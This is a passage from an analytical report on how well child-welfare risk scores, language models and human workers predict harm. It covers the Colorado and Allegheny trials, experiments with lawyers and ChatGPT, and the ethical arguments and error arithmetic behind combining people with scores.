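Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman set out to study whether a similar tool changed investigation decisions, new referrals, foster placements and the time decisions took. The developers say in their own report, the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019), that they had validated the tool against records of severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents.

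This trial assigned the score by team and day, not by household. A family could therefore be discussed first by a team without the score and, after a later report, by a team with it. If half the teams had the score on any given day, a child with three referrals would have a 7 in 8 chance of having at least one discussed by a team that saw the score. Few frequently reported children would be left to show what happens without the score, and the score should matter most for these children. This hardly affects a study of individual decisions, but it makes effects on children's later lives hard to detect. The pandemic also disrupted the trial.

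According to Grimon and Mills, the Douglas County trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but had too little statistical power to detect effects on later outcomes. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the trial's three researchers and a colleague, reports that teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. This change could protect more children or just lead to more investigations, and without data on harm, no one can tell whether the extra investigations involved the right families.

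In the later paper, researchers examined what teams said when they saw a score. They analysed transcripts of meetings the county had recorded soon after introducing the tool, covering 207 referrals, only some of which came with a score. They found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. One team had planned to screen out a report of physical abuse, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16, because nobody could rule out that the child's cuts were inflicted. Another team saw a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse and asked colleagues who were already investigating the family to look into the new concern as well.

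More often, teams welcomed a score that matched their view and found reasons to dismiss one that did not. They found scores in the middle of the range of little use. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The worker could have learned this from the screen, which also showed the percentage of children placed in care at each score, but the teams discussed only the score.

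The researchers did not follow what happened to the children, so it is not possible to tell whether the reversals or the refusals were correct. One team screened out a neglect report with a score of 19, reasoning that the child had food and soap and had got home from school. That may have been a sensible judgement about a strict household or a false negative.

The score seems to have had more effect in the other county than in Douglas County, and the timing may help explain why. Douglas County teams were told to look at the score after their initial discussion, when they had usually settled on a decision. Grimon and Mills's teams looked at it after hearing the allegation but before deliberating, so it could affect their discussion. Some participants in Scotland wanted reporters to decide before seeing a score so that they wouldn't defer to it. The Douglas County trial suggests that this safeguard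 has a drawback, since people who have already decided tend to look for reasons to dismiss the score. However, the counties also differed in their training and in how new the tool was, and neither trial deliberately varied when teams saw the score.

A much larger study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), was not randomised. It used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 from a county in the western United States, where a technical timing fault meant that teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan compared how decisions in the two sessions changed after the tool was introduced. With the score available, teams screened in fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the families they screened in to a less intrusive kind of assessment. Decisions about higher-risk referrals did not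 change, and the effects weakened over time.

This pattern differs from the results of both Colorado trials. In Douglas County the change was at the high end of the scale, and in Grimon and Mills's county there was no change in screening by score. Vaithianathan helped design these tools and leads the wider research programme that includes Grimon and Mills's trial.

### Different information

Workers already had access to nearly everything the model used. With unlimited time, a team could have read every past referral and learned more than a single score conveys. But teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral, including about three on the family's history. One worker mentioned a family with 29 earlier entries. A tired or hurried team may miss something in a record that long, while a model can score it the same way every time.

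The team has information that the model lacks, most importantly the allegation itself. Eiermann and colleagues found that workers also considered whether the caller was reliable, and often doubted adults in the middle of a divorce. They knew about custody arrangements, such as a child living temporarily with a new step-parent, and about counselling or other help the family was already getting. They distinguished a parent who drinks from one who drinks and then drives the child home.

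A score can therefore be informative without being a good guide to what the team should do. A family with a long history and a trivial new complaint gets a high score, though there is little reason to investigate. A family with no record might score only 1, even if the child has a broken arm.

Grimon and Mills include a simple model of how the two kinds of information could work together. A child's true risk is *r*, and a worker perceives it with some error, as m = r + ε. The worker's best estimate is a weighted average of that perception and the average risk among all children, α:

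estimate = (1 − γ) × α + γ × m, where γ = V(r) / [V(r) + V(ε)]

V means variance. The noisier the worker's perception, the more she should fall back on the average. The variance of her remaining error is

V(r) × V(ε) / [V(r) + V(ε)]

If true risk and noise both have a variance of 1, the error remaining in the workers' estimates has a variance of 0.50. Halving the variance of the noise cuts the error variance by a third, to 0.33. The estimates improve because the score helps workers understand the case, even though they never treat the score as a rule to follow.

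The model explains how a score could help without making high-scoring children more likely to be investigated. But it assumes that the tool reduces noise, so it is not evidence that the tool did so. If workers misunderstand the score, the tool could add noise instead. Some workers in Douglas County wrongly believed that the score took account of parents' criminal records. A team that had read about an arrest might then assume that a high score already included it, or that a low score meant the arrest did not matter.

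Leaving the allegation out of the model might have helped workers. Grimon and Mills think it reminded them that they had something to contribute and made it easier to know when to disagree with the score. A model that also used the new report might be more accurate on its own, but workers would find it harder to tell which of their concerns the score already reflected. The trial did not test such a model, so this comparison is a guess.

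### Estimating what the score would have done alone

Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the score did better than workers without it and better than the score alone. Families were randomly assigned, so they could compare workers with and without the score directly. No case was decided by the score alone. State law requires the agency to investigate some allegations whatever the family's history, and forbids it to investigate others without evidence of maltreatment. Grimon and Mills therefore had to estimate what would have happened if the agency had ranked the children by score and screened in the top 30%.

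The researchers sorted the children in the control group by the team's actual decision and the decision the score would have implied. Because screen-in rates barely varied with the score, the two decisions would have matched about as often as expected by chance. On that assumption, 1,000 children would divide roughly as follows.

| Who would investigate | Children | Outcome used in the estimate |
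|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | What actually happened |
| Neither | 490 | What actually happened |
| Team only | 210 | What actually happened, as if losing the investigation did no harm |
| Score only | 210 | What actually happened, minus an assumed benefit from investigation |

The last two rows require assumptions. For children whom only the team would investigate, Grimon and Mills assumed that they would have been no worse off without a visit. This favours the score, because some of those visits probably protected someone. For children whom only the score would investigate, they calculated

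estimated harm = max(y − R, H)

where y is the child's actual harm index, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation and H is the lowest possible value of the index, for a child with none of the relevant hospital visits. If R is 0.5, a child at 2 moves to 1.5, but a child already at the minimum stays there. Most children had no hospital visit at all after the referral, so for many of the 210 an investigation could not improve the index, however good it was. The researchers repeated the calculation with many values of R because nobody knows the true one.

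The result is a best case for the score acting alone. Workers with the score did better than this when R was below 1 standard deviation, a range Grimon and Mills consider realistic, and about as well when R was larger. But the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills write in their abstract that workers and the score together "would outperform algorithmic automation", which is a stronger claim than the calculation supports.

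The calculation favours the score too much in one respect, because it assumes that investigations would help the 210 children the score would add but not the 210 it would drop. If they help both groups, the score alone would do worse than its best case, and the combination's advantage would be larger than it appears. So the researchers' conclusion may well be correct, even though their data cannot confirm it.

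The method also cannot show whether the score alone would have done better or worse than workers alone. It assumes that switching from workers to the score can help children but never harm them, which guarantees a result in the score's favour.

In their other approach, Grimon and Mills examine whether teams should have relied on the score a little more. An agency could require an investigation for every child with a score of 20, much as Allegheny's mandatory screen-in rule does for high placement scores. When teams didn't have the tool, the children with a score of 20 whom they screened out went on to have a harm index nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a mandatory rule would have reached some children in serious danger. When teams could see the score, the harm index of those they screened out was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average. A mandatory rule would have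 added little, because the teams had apparently found most of the endangered children without investigating more of those with a 20.

If this is right, it is a strong argument for letting workers overrule the score. But the drop of 0.46 had a p-value of 0.07 and is based on the small group of screened-out children who had the highest score. Average later harm is also only a rough guide to how much a visit would have helped.

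The score alone would also have screened in significantly more Hispanic children and more children from low-income families for investigation than workers did on their own. This estimate needs fewer assumptions because it depends only on the ranking, not on the effects of an investigation. The extra investigations did not appear to reduce harm more for those groups.

The researchers then replaced the real score with a perfect "oracle", which ranks children by the hospital harm they went on to suffer and investigates the worst 30%. The oracle would do better than workers who had the real score if an investigation reduced harm by more than 0.5 standard deviations. A better algorithm could therefore outperform those workers, but only if it identified the most endangered children much more accurately than the real score did and investigating them greatly reduced harm. The calculation again assumes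 that dropping an investigation harms no one.

The oracle exercise would have dropped about two-thirds of the families whom workers screened in. The remaining third is barely more than the 30% expected if workers had chosen at random. The overlap may be small partly because investigations prevented harm, which would remove workers' most successful choices from the oracle's list. Workers also have to follow the law, and many kinds of neglect never lead to a hospital visit. Even so, the small overlap suggests that workers without the score had a lot of room to improve on this outcome.

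### When combinations do better

Workers with a score may do better than workers without one and still do worse than the score alone. A combination passes the equal-workload test set out at the start if it finds more harmed children than either workers or the score alone would with the same number of investigations. Across many kinds of task, combining human judgement with a score usually does not improve on the better of the two.

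Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by a Hedges' g of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If performance follows a normal distribution, a randomly chosen result from the combination would beat one from the better of the two alone about 44% of the time.

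A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found a larger gap. It used a system in which AI agents search for new experiments, extract the results and update the average, with little human involvement. In experiments that also tested AI alone, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of humans alone or AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). This confidence interval overlaps a good deal with the earlier one, so combinations have not necessarily become less effective.

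The benchmark is demanding. If researchers pick the better of two deciders after seeing the results, they will sometimes pick one that was just lucky, and the combination is then compared with an inflated score. This could explain part of the gap, particularly in small experiments where people and AI are about equally good.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI gave better results than the best single decider when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse results when the AI alone outperformed people. One plausible reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, whereas many overrides by people who are worse than the AI replace a right answer with a wrong one. This explanation fits the small set of overrides in California, where workers' changes to a scoring form seemed, if anything, to make its predictions worse.

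Grimon and Mills see their results as consistent with this finding, because their workers had information the model lacked and understood what it left out. But their estimates cannot establish that workers without the score would have outperformed the score alone, even with this extra information. The oracle exercise gives some reason to doubt it for hospital harm. If the score alone was better on that outcome, Colorado would be an exception to the pattern in the meta-analysis.

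Colorado might be an exception for two reasons. When a person and a model work from the same data, the person can add little except a different way of weighing it, but Colorado's teams also had the full allegation, which the model had never processed. The teams were also choosing whom a visit might help, while the model was predicting who would enter foster care. A person can improve on a score that predicts the wrong outcome, even if she predicts that outcome less accurately than the model does.

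Colorado's trials compared workers who had a score with workers who did not. Testing the score by itself would require assigning some cases to the score alone and comparing all three groups on the same outcome. Colorado's agencies could not legally do that with real families, but an experiment on written cases can include a score-only group without putting any child at risk.

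## Experiments on written cases with lawyers, judges and language models

Researchers can show two readers the same written case, one with a high risk score and the other with a low one, which no agency could do with a real child. Trail (2024) used this method in *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making* to test whether a risk score would change legal decisions about removal. Judges make the final decision on removals in the United States, but according to Trail, neither they nor the lawyers who appear before them had used a score in these cases.

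### Two children and a random score

Trail collected 255 completed responses, mostly from lawyers who work in child welfare or juvenile law. Only ten participants were judges, which is too few to learn much about judges.

Participants read two cases based on real disputes in Texas and answered as if they were the judge. Jonas is ten, and the concerns are neglect and possibly a lack of medical care. Carlos is five and may also be neglected. For each boy, participants rated on a six-point scale how likely they would be to order that he go into state custody, go to a foster home or stay with his mother. They then saw a randomly chosen risk score, labelled low, medium or high, and were told the algorithm was 90% accurate. After that, they answered the same questions "given the new predictive risk modeling score".

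The table shows how much the second answers of people who saw a medium or high score differed from those of people who saw a low score, after adjusting for first answers. The differences are in points on the six-point scale.

| Order | Medium score, compared with low | High score, compared with low |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas into state custody | +0.29 | +0.61 |
| Jonas into a foster home | +0.17 (not significant) | +0.72 |
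| Jonas stays with his mother | −0.31 | −0.88 |
| Carlos into state custody | +0.37 | +0.79 |
| Carlos into a foster home | +0.35 | +0.78 |
| Carlos stays with his mother | −0.31 | −0.78 |

A high score moved all six answers towards removal. A medium score had about half the effect or less, and did not significantly change answers about a foster home for Jonas. Participants' first answers were still the best predictor of their second answers. Their confidence averaged about 3.6 out of 5 both before and after they saw the score.

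Everyone in Trail's experiment saw a score, and Trail compared people who saw a medium score with people who saw a low one. The results therefore do not establish Trail's conclusion that even a medium score pushes lawyers towards removal. They would look the same if a medium score had no effect and a low score reassured people. That explanation would also fit better with Douglas County, where Eiermann and colleagues found that hotline teams disregarded scores in the middle of the range. The same problem affects the reported effects of low scores, most of which are the high-score results with the sign reversed.

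An average shift of less than one point would change the actual order only for people who were close to undecided. The wording of the second question also invited participants to reconsider, so some may have changed their answers because they thought the researcher expected them to.

Trail links the results to anchoring, in which people's judgements move towards a number they have seen, even an arbitrary one. He cites research showing that anchors affect the damages and prison sentences that judges set. But his participants had a good reason to change their minds, because they had read that the algorithm was 90% accurate. Suppose this means that it gives a high score to 90% of children who would be harmed at home and to 10% of those who would not. A judge who estimated the risk at 50% should raise that estimate to 90% after seeing a high score. With the invented score from the start of this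 report, which flags 70% of harmed children and 28% of the others, the judge should raise it only to 71%.

Trail acknowledges that none of the real models he discusses is 90% accurate, and that lawyers might respond differently to a lower figure. Varying the stated accuracy would show whether people adjust the weight they give the score. To test for anchoring, researchers could tell some participants that the number came from a random draw, in which case any effect it still had would be an error.

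### Influence and improvement

Trail's experiment shows that a score can influence legal decisions, but it could not show that a score improves them. Jonas's circumstances were the same whichever score a participant saw, so if there is a right decision for him, the high and low scores cannot both have moved people towards it. The cases also had no known outcomes to check the answers against.

To test whether scores improve decisions, researchers would need written versions of past cases in which the child stayed at home and the later outcome is on record. Some participants would see no score, and others would see the score a real model gave the child, even when it was wrong. The errors should be the model's own, because participants might easily spot absurd scores invented by researchers.

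Suppose the outcome is hospital treatment for an injury within two years, and half the children in the sample had it. Participants without a score predict it correctly in 60% of cases, and the model does so in 70%. When participants see a correct score, they are right 75% of the time, but when they see a wrong one, they are right only 40% of the time. Overall, people with the score are right in

0.70 × 75% + 0.30 × 40% = 64.5%

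of cases. They do better than people alone but worse than the score alone. If the model were right in only 55% of cases and people responded to it in the same way, their accuracy would fall to about 59%, slightly below what they achieved without it. An equally strong influence can therefore help or harm, depending on how often the score is right and how well people recognise its mistakes.

Researchers could also calculate the score's accuracy on the same cases, which would provide the score-only group that the Colorado trials lacked. However, participants could not look up a family's records, which Allegheny's workers could do when the tool displayed wrong scores, so the experiment might underestimate how many errors people catch in practice.

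### ChatGPT and 581 social workers

Wilkins and Benett (2025), in *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, compared forecasts from a language model, ChatGPT 3.5, with those that 581 social workers had already made. The forecasts covered 12 referrals with known outcomes, which one English local authority had received in 2020. The researchers asked ChatGPT to act as an experienced child protection social worker and estimate the chance of various later events.

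One referral came from a mental-health nurse worried about Aadesh, an 11-year-old whose uncle was using drugs in the family home. Two questions, each with four possible answers, were the same for every referral: what the authority would do in response, and what kind of plan, if any, the child would have within 12 weeks. Three more questions were specific to the case, such as whether Aadesh would come into care within six months.

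Wilkins and Benett measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible answer, one takes the difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), squares it, and adds up the results. If someone gives a 70% chance of an event that does happen, the score is

(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18

Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. ChatGPT averaged 0.42 and the social workers 0.49, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). The test treated the two sets of scores as unrelated, although they concerned the same referrals. Comparing the published averages referral by referral gives a p-value of about 0.05, which is still borderline.

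Giving every possible answer an equal chance would score 0.50 on a yes-or-no question and 0.75 on a question with four answers, for an average of 0.60 across the five questions. The social workers, at 0.49, and ChatGPT both did better than that, though knowing that emergency removals are rare would also have helped.

Wilkins and Benett report that ChatGPT beat the average social worker on 11 of the 12 referrals, but in their table it won on ten, lost on one and tied on one, with both scoring 0.34. The figures for the tied referral must contain a mistake, because they give the best individual social worker a score of 0.40, which is worse than the average.

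The most accurate social worker scored 0.22 overall, far better than ChatGPT. But the social workers made about 36 judgements each on average, too few to cover every question, and the best score among 581 people usually reflects luck as well as skill.

The comparison with the average individual also doesn't show how a group would have performed. Suppose one social worker gives an event a 30% chance and another gives it 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.02, an average of 0.50. If they average their forecasts first, they get 60%, which scores 0.32. An averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, and it scores better whenever people disagree. A panel of social workers might therefore have matched or beaten ChatGPT.

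Wilkins and Benett suggest that ChatGPT may have done well because it does not get tired or bored, and because some social workers may have said what they would do themselves instead of predicting what would happen. Many questions were about the agency's own actions, such as holding a meeting or visiting the home. None was directly about whether someone would harm the child, so an error is a poor forecast of what agencies and families did rather than a missed case of abuse.

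The result is also dated, because much more capable models have replaced ChatGPT 3.5 and could do better or worse on these questions. Wilkins and Benett asked ChatGPT for each forecast only once, so they could not measure its consistency. They recommend asking several times and averaging the answers.

Few other studies make this direct comparison. The National Children's Advocacy Center's April 2026 bibliography, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare*, lists no other work from 2025 or 2026 that compares a language model's judgements with social workers', although the Center warns that the list may be incomplete.

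### Reading a file and recommending a removal

Stoll, Perron and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks*, cite earlier studies in which language models identified drug problems, domestic violence and firearms in child-welfare records about as accurately as experts. Their own study tested models on a harder task, determining whether a report describes a mother or father as failing to cooperate with child protection services.

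One study tested three versions of Qwen3, an openly available model family, on reports from the canton of Zurich. For 100 reports, two experts with social-work training independently judged each parent's cooperation, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The largest model matched this consensus in 89% of the 200 judgements (kappa = 0.76), and the smallest in 80%.

The model did better on mothers (kappa 0.85) than on fathers (0.66). Before their discussion, the two experts had also agreed more about mothers (0.71) than about fathers (0.65). Stoll and colleagues think the difference is mainly due to the reports, because social workers tend to write less about fathers and in less detail.

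The model's kappa measures its agreement with the experts' consensus, while the experts' lower figures measure their agreement with each other, so these figures do not show that the model was more reliable than the experts. Measured against the consensus, the experts scored 0.88 and 0.80, both higher than the model, but they had an advantage because they had helped write the consensus.

The 89% also depends on how the researchers grouped the answers. They first asked whether a parent was cooperative, uncooperative, or not described clearly enough to tell, and the model matched the experts 78% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89% when the researchers combined the cooperative and unclear groups, which the experts had found hard to separate.

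This task is very different from recommending a removal. Another reader can check the text to see whether a report describes a father as missing appointments, but deciding to remove his child requires forecasting what will happen at home and judging how much danger justifies separating them. The professionals who read about Dana largely agreed on the danger but not on removal, and a model that reads files accurately would not settle that disagreement.

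Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit at a Canadian agency. A language model and a simpler tool for sorting text by topic could track how cases progressed, but they missed developments that required a social worker's judgement, which were the ones practitioners would have wanted help with.

A model can also extract an opinion and make it look like a fact. The Zurich reports contain the social worker's account of the parents, who might describe the same meetings differently. Stoll and colleagues gave the model a definition of non-cooperation that included being under a formal legal instruction from the child protection authority, so the authority's own decision could count as evidence against a parent.

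### Measuring a language model's errors

Language models can also be inconsistent, because they usually choose each word partly at random. Stoll and colleagues used a setting that allows some of this randomness, so the same report could receive different answers on different runs. Their performance measures compare the model's answers with the experts' answers, not with its own answers on other runs. If a model recommended removing a particular child on only some runs, the family's outcome could depend on which run was used.

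Researchers could measure the consistency of a language model's answers by running the same case many times and by rewording it without changing the facts. A model that gives the same answer on every run might still change it when a social worker writes "often drunk" instead of "frequently intoxicated". Turning off the model's randomness would make its answers to identical text more consistent, but not less sensitive to wording or more accurate.

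Developers test a predictive risk model on past cases, so they can attach a percentage to each score, such as the 48% chance of foster placement at a score of 20 in Grimon and Mills's county. If a language model rates a case 20 on a scale of 1 to 20, nobody knows what percentage that represents or how often such ratings are wrong until someone checks them against outcomes.

An agency could test a language model's ratings against the outcomes of old cases. Suppose the model gives 200 referred children an 80% chance of a hospital-treated injury within two years, and 50 of them have one. The true rate is 25%, and if the agency acted on every 80% rating, 150 of the 200 would be false positives. If the ratings ranked children well, the agency could still use them by treating "80%" as 25%. But it would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the instructions, because either change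 could alter the ratings.

A published error rate does not make a fitted score trustworthy either. A 2025 review of 11 studies of machine-learning models for child protection, summarised by the National Children's Advocacy Center, judged every study to have a high or unclear risk of bias. Reviewers could at least examine those studies' results, whereas an agency that asks a general-purpose chatbot to rate a referral has no comparable evidence unless it tests that use itself.

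## The argument that human decisions are also often wrong

When critics point to a risk score's errors, its supporters often reply that people make errors too. The parent in SCRA's workshops who said that panels "can make wrong decisions as well" made this point, and so have officials. In MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, Erin Dalton, then deputy director of Allegheny County's human services department, responds to critics of the county's tool by saying it is worth understanding how staff decided before they had it. Alex Adams, who heads the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF), complained in December 2025 that agencies had relied on individual judgement for too long, as StateScoop reported. *HHS offers states $6M for predictive child welfare systems* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that by May 2026 his agency was offering states money to adopt such tools.

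Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone has to decide what to do about each child, with or without a score.
2. People often decide wrongly.
3. On the same cases, and by the same yardstick, the score is wrong less often.
4. The agency should therefore use the score, either alone or to advise people.

The fact that people often decide wrongly does not by itself support either version of the conclusion. If workers are wrong in 30% of cases, a score that is wrong in 20% would be better and one that is wrong in 40% would be worse. An agency that knows only the workers' error rate cannot tell which kind of score it has. Some human errors also come from the difficulty of the cases, which also limits a model. For example, nobody can reliably foresee whether a father will start drinking again.

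Using a score to advise workers also requires knowing their error rate after they have seen it, because a weak score can make their decisions worse.

Pointing out human error does answer the objection that an agency should reject a score simply because it is sometimes wrong, since by that standard the agency could not rely on its staff either.

Some figures that seem to show human error do so only if the risk score is right. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services argues for its tool by reporting that, before the tool was introduced, workers screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. A predictive model probably assigned those risk levels. If so, the percentages measure how often workers disagreed with the model, and the workers could have been right every time.

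### Dare and Gambrill's defence

The fullest version of the argument is an ethical analysis that Allegheny County commissioned before it launched the tool. Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it. The county's Department of Human Services published it in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017).

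Dare and Gambrill accept that any model will flag some safe children and miss some endangered ones. They argue that the ethical question is how its benefits and drawbacks compare with those of the plausible alternatives, since the county will keep making these decisions with or without the model. They claim that predictive risk models make fewer errors than forms completed by hand, and fewer than "even very good child protection professionals". They also consider models more transparent, because an agency can estimate a model's error rates and plan for them. If all this is true, a county that declines to use the model accepts avoidable errors and needs a reason for doing so. Dare and Gambrill see "significant ethical issues" in not using the most accurate measure.

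Their approval came with conditions. Staff must be able to use their own judgement and must understand that the score can put families in the wrong category. The help that follows must be effective because, as with asthma, more diagnosis does no good without effective treatment. The county must not use the tool as a chance to cut spending on child protection. Richard Wexler, who runs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), a families' advocacy group, quotes a newspaper article that omitted these conditions and gave their conclusion as a finding that it would be unethical not to use the tool.

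In NCCPR's *Predictive analytics in Pittsburgh child welfare* (2018), Wexler criticizes the review as superficial and not really independent. Dare had co-authored papers with Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the tool's design. Wexler allows that Dare may still have been objective, and he praises the county director of the time for keeping families together. He worries more about what later directors might do with the tool.

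The argument's weakness is the evidence for its claim about accuracy, on which the rest depends, rather than the past collaboration. Dare and Gambrill gave no error rates for the county's workers or for the model, and every work in their reference list has a reviewer or a developer among its authors. They also wrote before any worker had used the score. Cheng and colleagues later found that the score alone did somewhat better than the workers, but they measured this by outcomes that the agency's own decisions affect.

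Other public bodies have found that their models did not produce the results they expected. Joanna Redden, of Western University in Canada, told a webinar in February 2026 that her team had identified 61 automated systems that governments in several countries had paused or cancelled by 2021, according to the transcript, *Emerging Insights*, from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection. *Researching AI Applications in Child Welfare*, a set of slides by Redden and Guha, lists doubts about effectiveness as a factor in 31 decisions to cancel. These cancellations show that an agency cannot assume a model will be more accurate than its staff, although the systems included some for policing and benefits, and the count does not measure what share of all systems fail.

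### Whether someone must decide anyway

When someone reports a child to a hotline, the agency has to screen the referral in or out. Dare and Gambrill thought it mattered ethically that the tool would score families only after such a call, because a call gives at least some reason to look into a family without its consent. If an agency scored every newborn, it would create a decision that nobody had previously needed to make, and any errors would add to those already being made. Wexler points out that the county had considered a model that would do this, and NCCPR (2022) reports that it was using a second algorithm by 2022. The ethics reviews of the second algorithm were generally favourable but raised what Wexler considers serious concerns.

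Even when someone must decide, the decision need not depend on a prediction about the family. Mayson, a legal scholar writing about criminal justice, argues that human and algorithmic predictions both carry past inequality into the future. In her view, we may be unable to measure some risks without racial distortion, and those risks cannot justify coercion. Hotline staff who applied this view might order an investigation whenever a caller describes something serious enough, and give no weight to the family's record. That would protect families from being judged on their past, but staff would have to treat the fifth report of an unexplained bruise like the first. Judging whether an allegation is serious also still involves some forecast of what will happen if nobody visits.

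### Errors learned from past decisions

A model trained on past child removals learns from the same decisions it is meant to improve. How much this matters depends on whether the people who made those decisions erred at random or tended to make the same mistakes.

If each worker has a 30% chance of wrongly leaving a child at home in a type of case that always calls for removal, the records will show removal in 70% of those cases. A model trained on them will estimate a 70% chance of removal, and an agency that removes the child whenever the estimate is above 50% will get every case right, which is better than the workers did. But if workers wrongly leave the child at home in 70% of cases, perhaps because they all underrate the same warning sign, the model will estimate a 30% chance and the agency will get every case wrong. Testing the model against more of the workers' decisions would not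 reveal the problem, because the new records contain the same mistake.

Shion Guha, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in his slides with Redden that such models often learn how the child-welfare system intervenes rather than the underlying harm. Stevie Glaberson, of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, made a similar point about Allegheny in a speech in June 2026. In *Data and Automation in the Family Policing System*, Glaberson (2026) argues that the tool may predict the risk that the system poses to a family, such as the chance that someone will report the family again or that the agency will separate it. The hospital data from Allegheny weaken the strongest form of this criticism, because children with higher scores were also treated for injuries at higher rates, but the data do not show how much of each score reflects danger and how much reflects past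 contact with officials.

Human error can be an argument against risk scores as well as for them. In *When Algorithms Replace Parents*, an article by Conservative Ladies of America, a mother from Washington State describes how professionals treated her as a threat when her family was in crisis. Although her complaint is about mistakes by people, she also opposes predictive models because she believes they would have counted her family's hospital visits and shelter stays as evidence that she was unsafe. This is only her account, but if officials misjudge a family and record their judgement, a model can repeat the mistake the next time someone reports that family.

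Dare and Gambrill knew that Allegheny's data contained racial disparities and might lead the model to overstate the risk to Black children. They compared this with police stop-and-search, where past stops of young Black men lead to more stops. They thought the hotline was different because a high score leads to a visit that can establish the family's real situation, and then to help if the family needs it. Glaberson objects that this argument uses investigators' good intentions to excuse extra investigations of Black families.

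Her objection has force, because Dare and Gambrill count stigma and unwarranted intrusion among the harms of a false positive. A visit can correct a score that is too high, but only after the family has been through an investigation. When a score is too low, nobody visits, so the error remains. If bias in the records makes some white children look safer than they are, visits won't correct their scores.

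Wexler told MuckRock that algorithms magnify bias. Estimates from Allegheny, however, show that the racial gap in screening narrowed slightly when workers used the score, although it would have been wider if decisions had followed the score alone. At the webinar, Vaithianathan claimed that randomised trials had consistently found smaller racial disparities with the tools. That is too strong, because the change in Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial was not significant in their preregistered test.

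### When people and the score miss the same children

A model applies its mistakes to every case, while mistakes vary from worker to worker. If a quarter of a hotline's screeners overlook a certain warning sign and three people report the same child, the chance that three randomly chosen screeners all overlook it is below 2%, so the child may still get attention. A model that overlooks the sign will do so all three times. Redden warned at the webinar that automation can speed up bias in this way.

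On the other hand, an agency can fix a model once for everyone, which is easier than retraining every screener. But it has to find the fault first, and a fault that made Allegheny's tool display wrong scores lasted 17 months. Workers also share some errors, because they attend the same training and because a whole office may become stricter after a child's death makes the news.

This matters most when an agency combines people with a score. Suppose that each misses 30% of harmed children, and the agency investigates when either flags a child. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they miss the same children, the combination still misses 30%. More generally,

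share missed by both = 0.09 + 0.21 × r

where r is the correlation between their misses among harmed children. If r is 0.5, they miss 19.5%. If it is negative, because each tends to catch the children whom the other misses, the share can fall below 9%, and even to zero.

False alarms need the same calculation. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 referrals are for children who will be harmed, and that people and the score each wrongly flag 20% of the other 900.

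| Rule | Harmed children missed | Needless investigations | All investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, or the score alone | 30 | 180 | 250 |
| Either flags, all errors independent | 9 | 324 | 415 |
| Either flags, same misses but independent false alarms | 30 | 324 | 394 |
| Either flags, all errors the same | 30 | 180 | 250 |
| Both must flag, all errors independent | 51 | 36 | 85 |

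With independent errors, the "either" rule finds 21 more harmed children and adds 144 needless investigations, or about seven for each additional child found. The score alone could also find more children if the agency investigated the 415 families with the highest scores. But to match the "either" rule, the 165 added families would have to include 21 of the 30 harmed children the score had missed, which is unlikely. Combining human judgment with the score is therefore valuable when their errors are independent. If they miss the same children but raise different false alarms, the agency investigates 144 more safe families without finding any more harmed children.

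The row closest to real life depends on the decision. Colorado's hotline teams heard the allegation, which the model did not use, so the teams and the model may have missed few of the same children. A Scottish panel and a score based on the same social-work reports would probably have many more misses in common. Nobody has measured r for harmed children in any of these places. Agreement across all referrals is a poor substitute, because most referrals concern children who will not be harmed.

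Showing people the score can raise r. If a worker would have spotted a danger but relaxes when she sees a wrongly low score, she repeats the score's error. This is another reason to record her view before she sees the score, as some participants in SCRA's study suggested.

### Missed harm and needless intervention

A more accurate instrument can still make more errors of one kind, although Dare and Gambrill write that more accurate instruments will produce fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. Suppose workers miss 30 harmed children and investigate 180 families needlessly, but with a stricter score they would miss 40 and investigate 110 needlessly. Total errors would fall from 210 to 150, so decisions would be more accurate overall, but ten more children would be left in danger.

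Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error, which counting them cannot settle. Let *w* be the number of needless investigations that would be as bad as missing one harmed child. The workers' errors are then as bad as 30*w* + 180 needless investigations, and the score's are as bad as 40*w* + 110. The score is better if *w* is below 7 and worse if it is above 7.

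The same weight also determines how much risk should trigger action. Acting makes sense when the chance of harm is greater than

1 / (1 + *w*)

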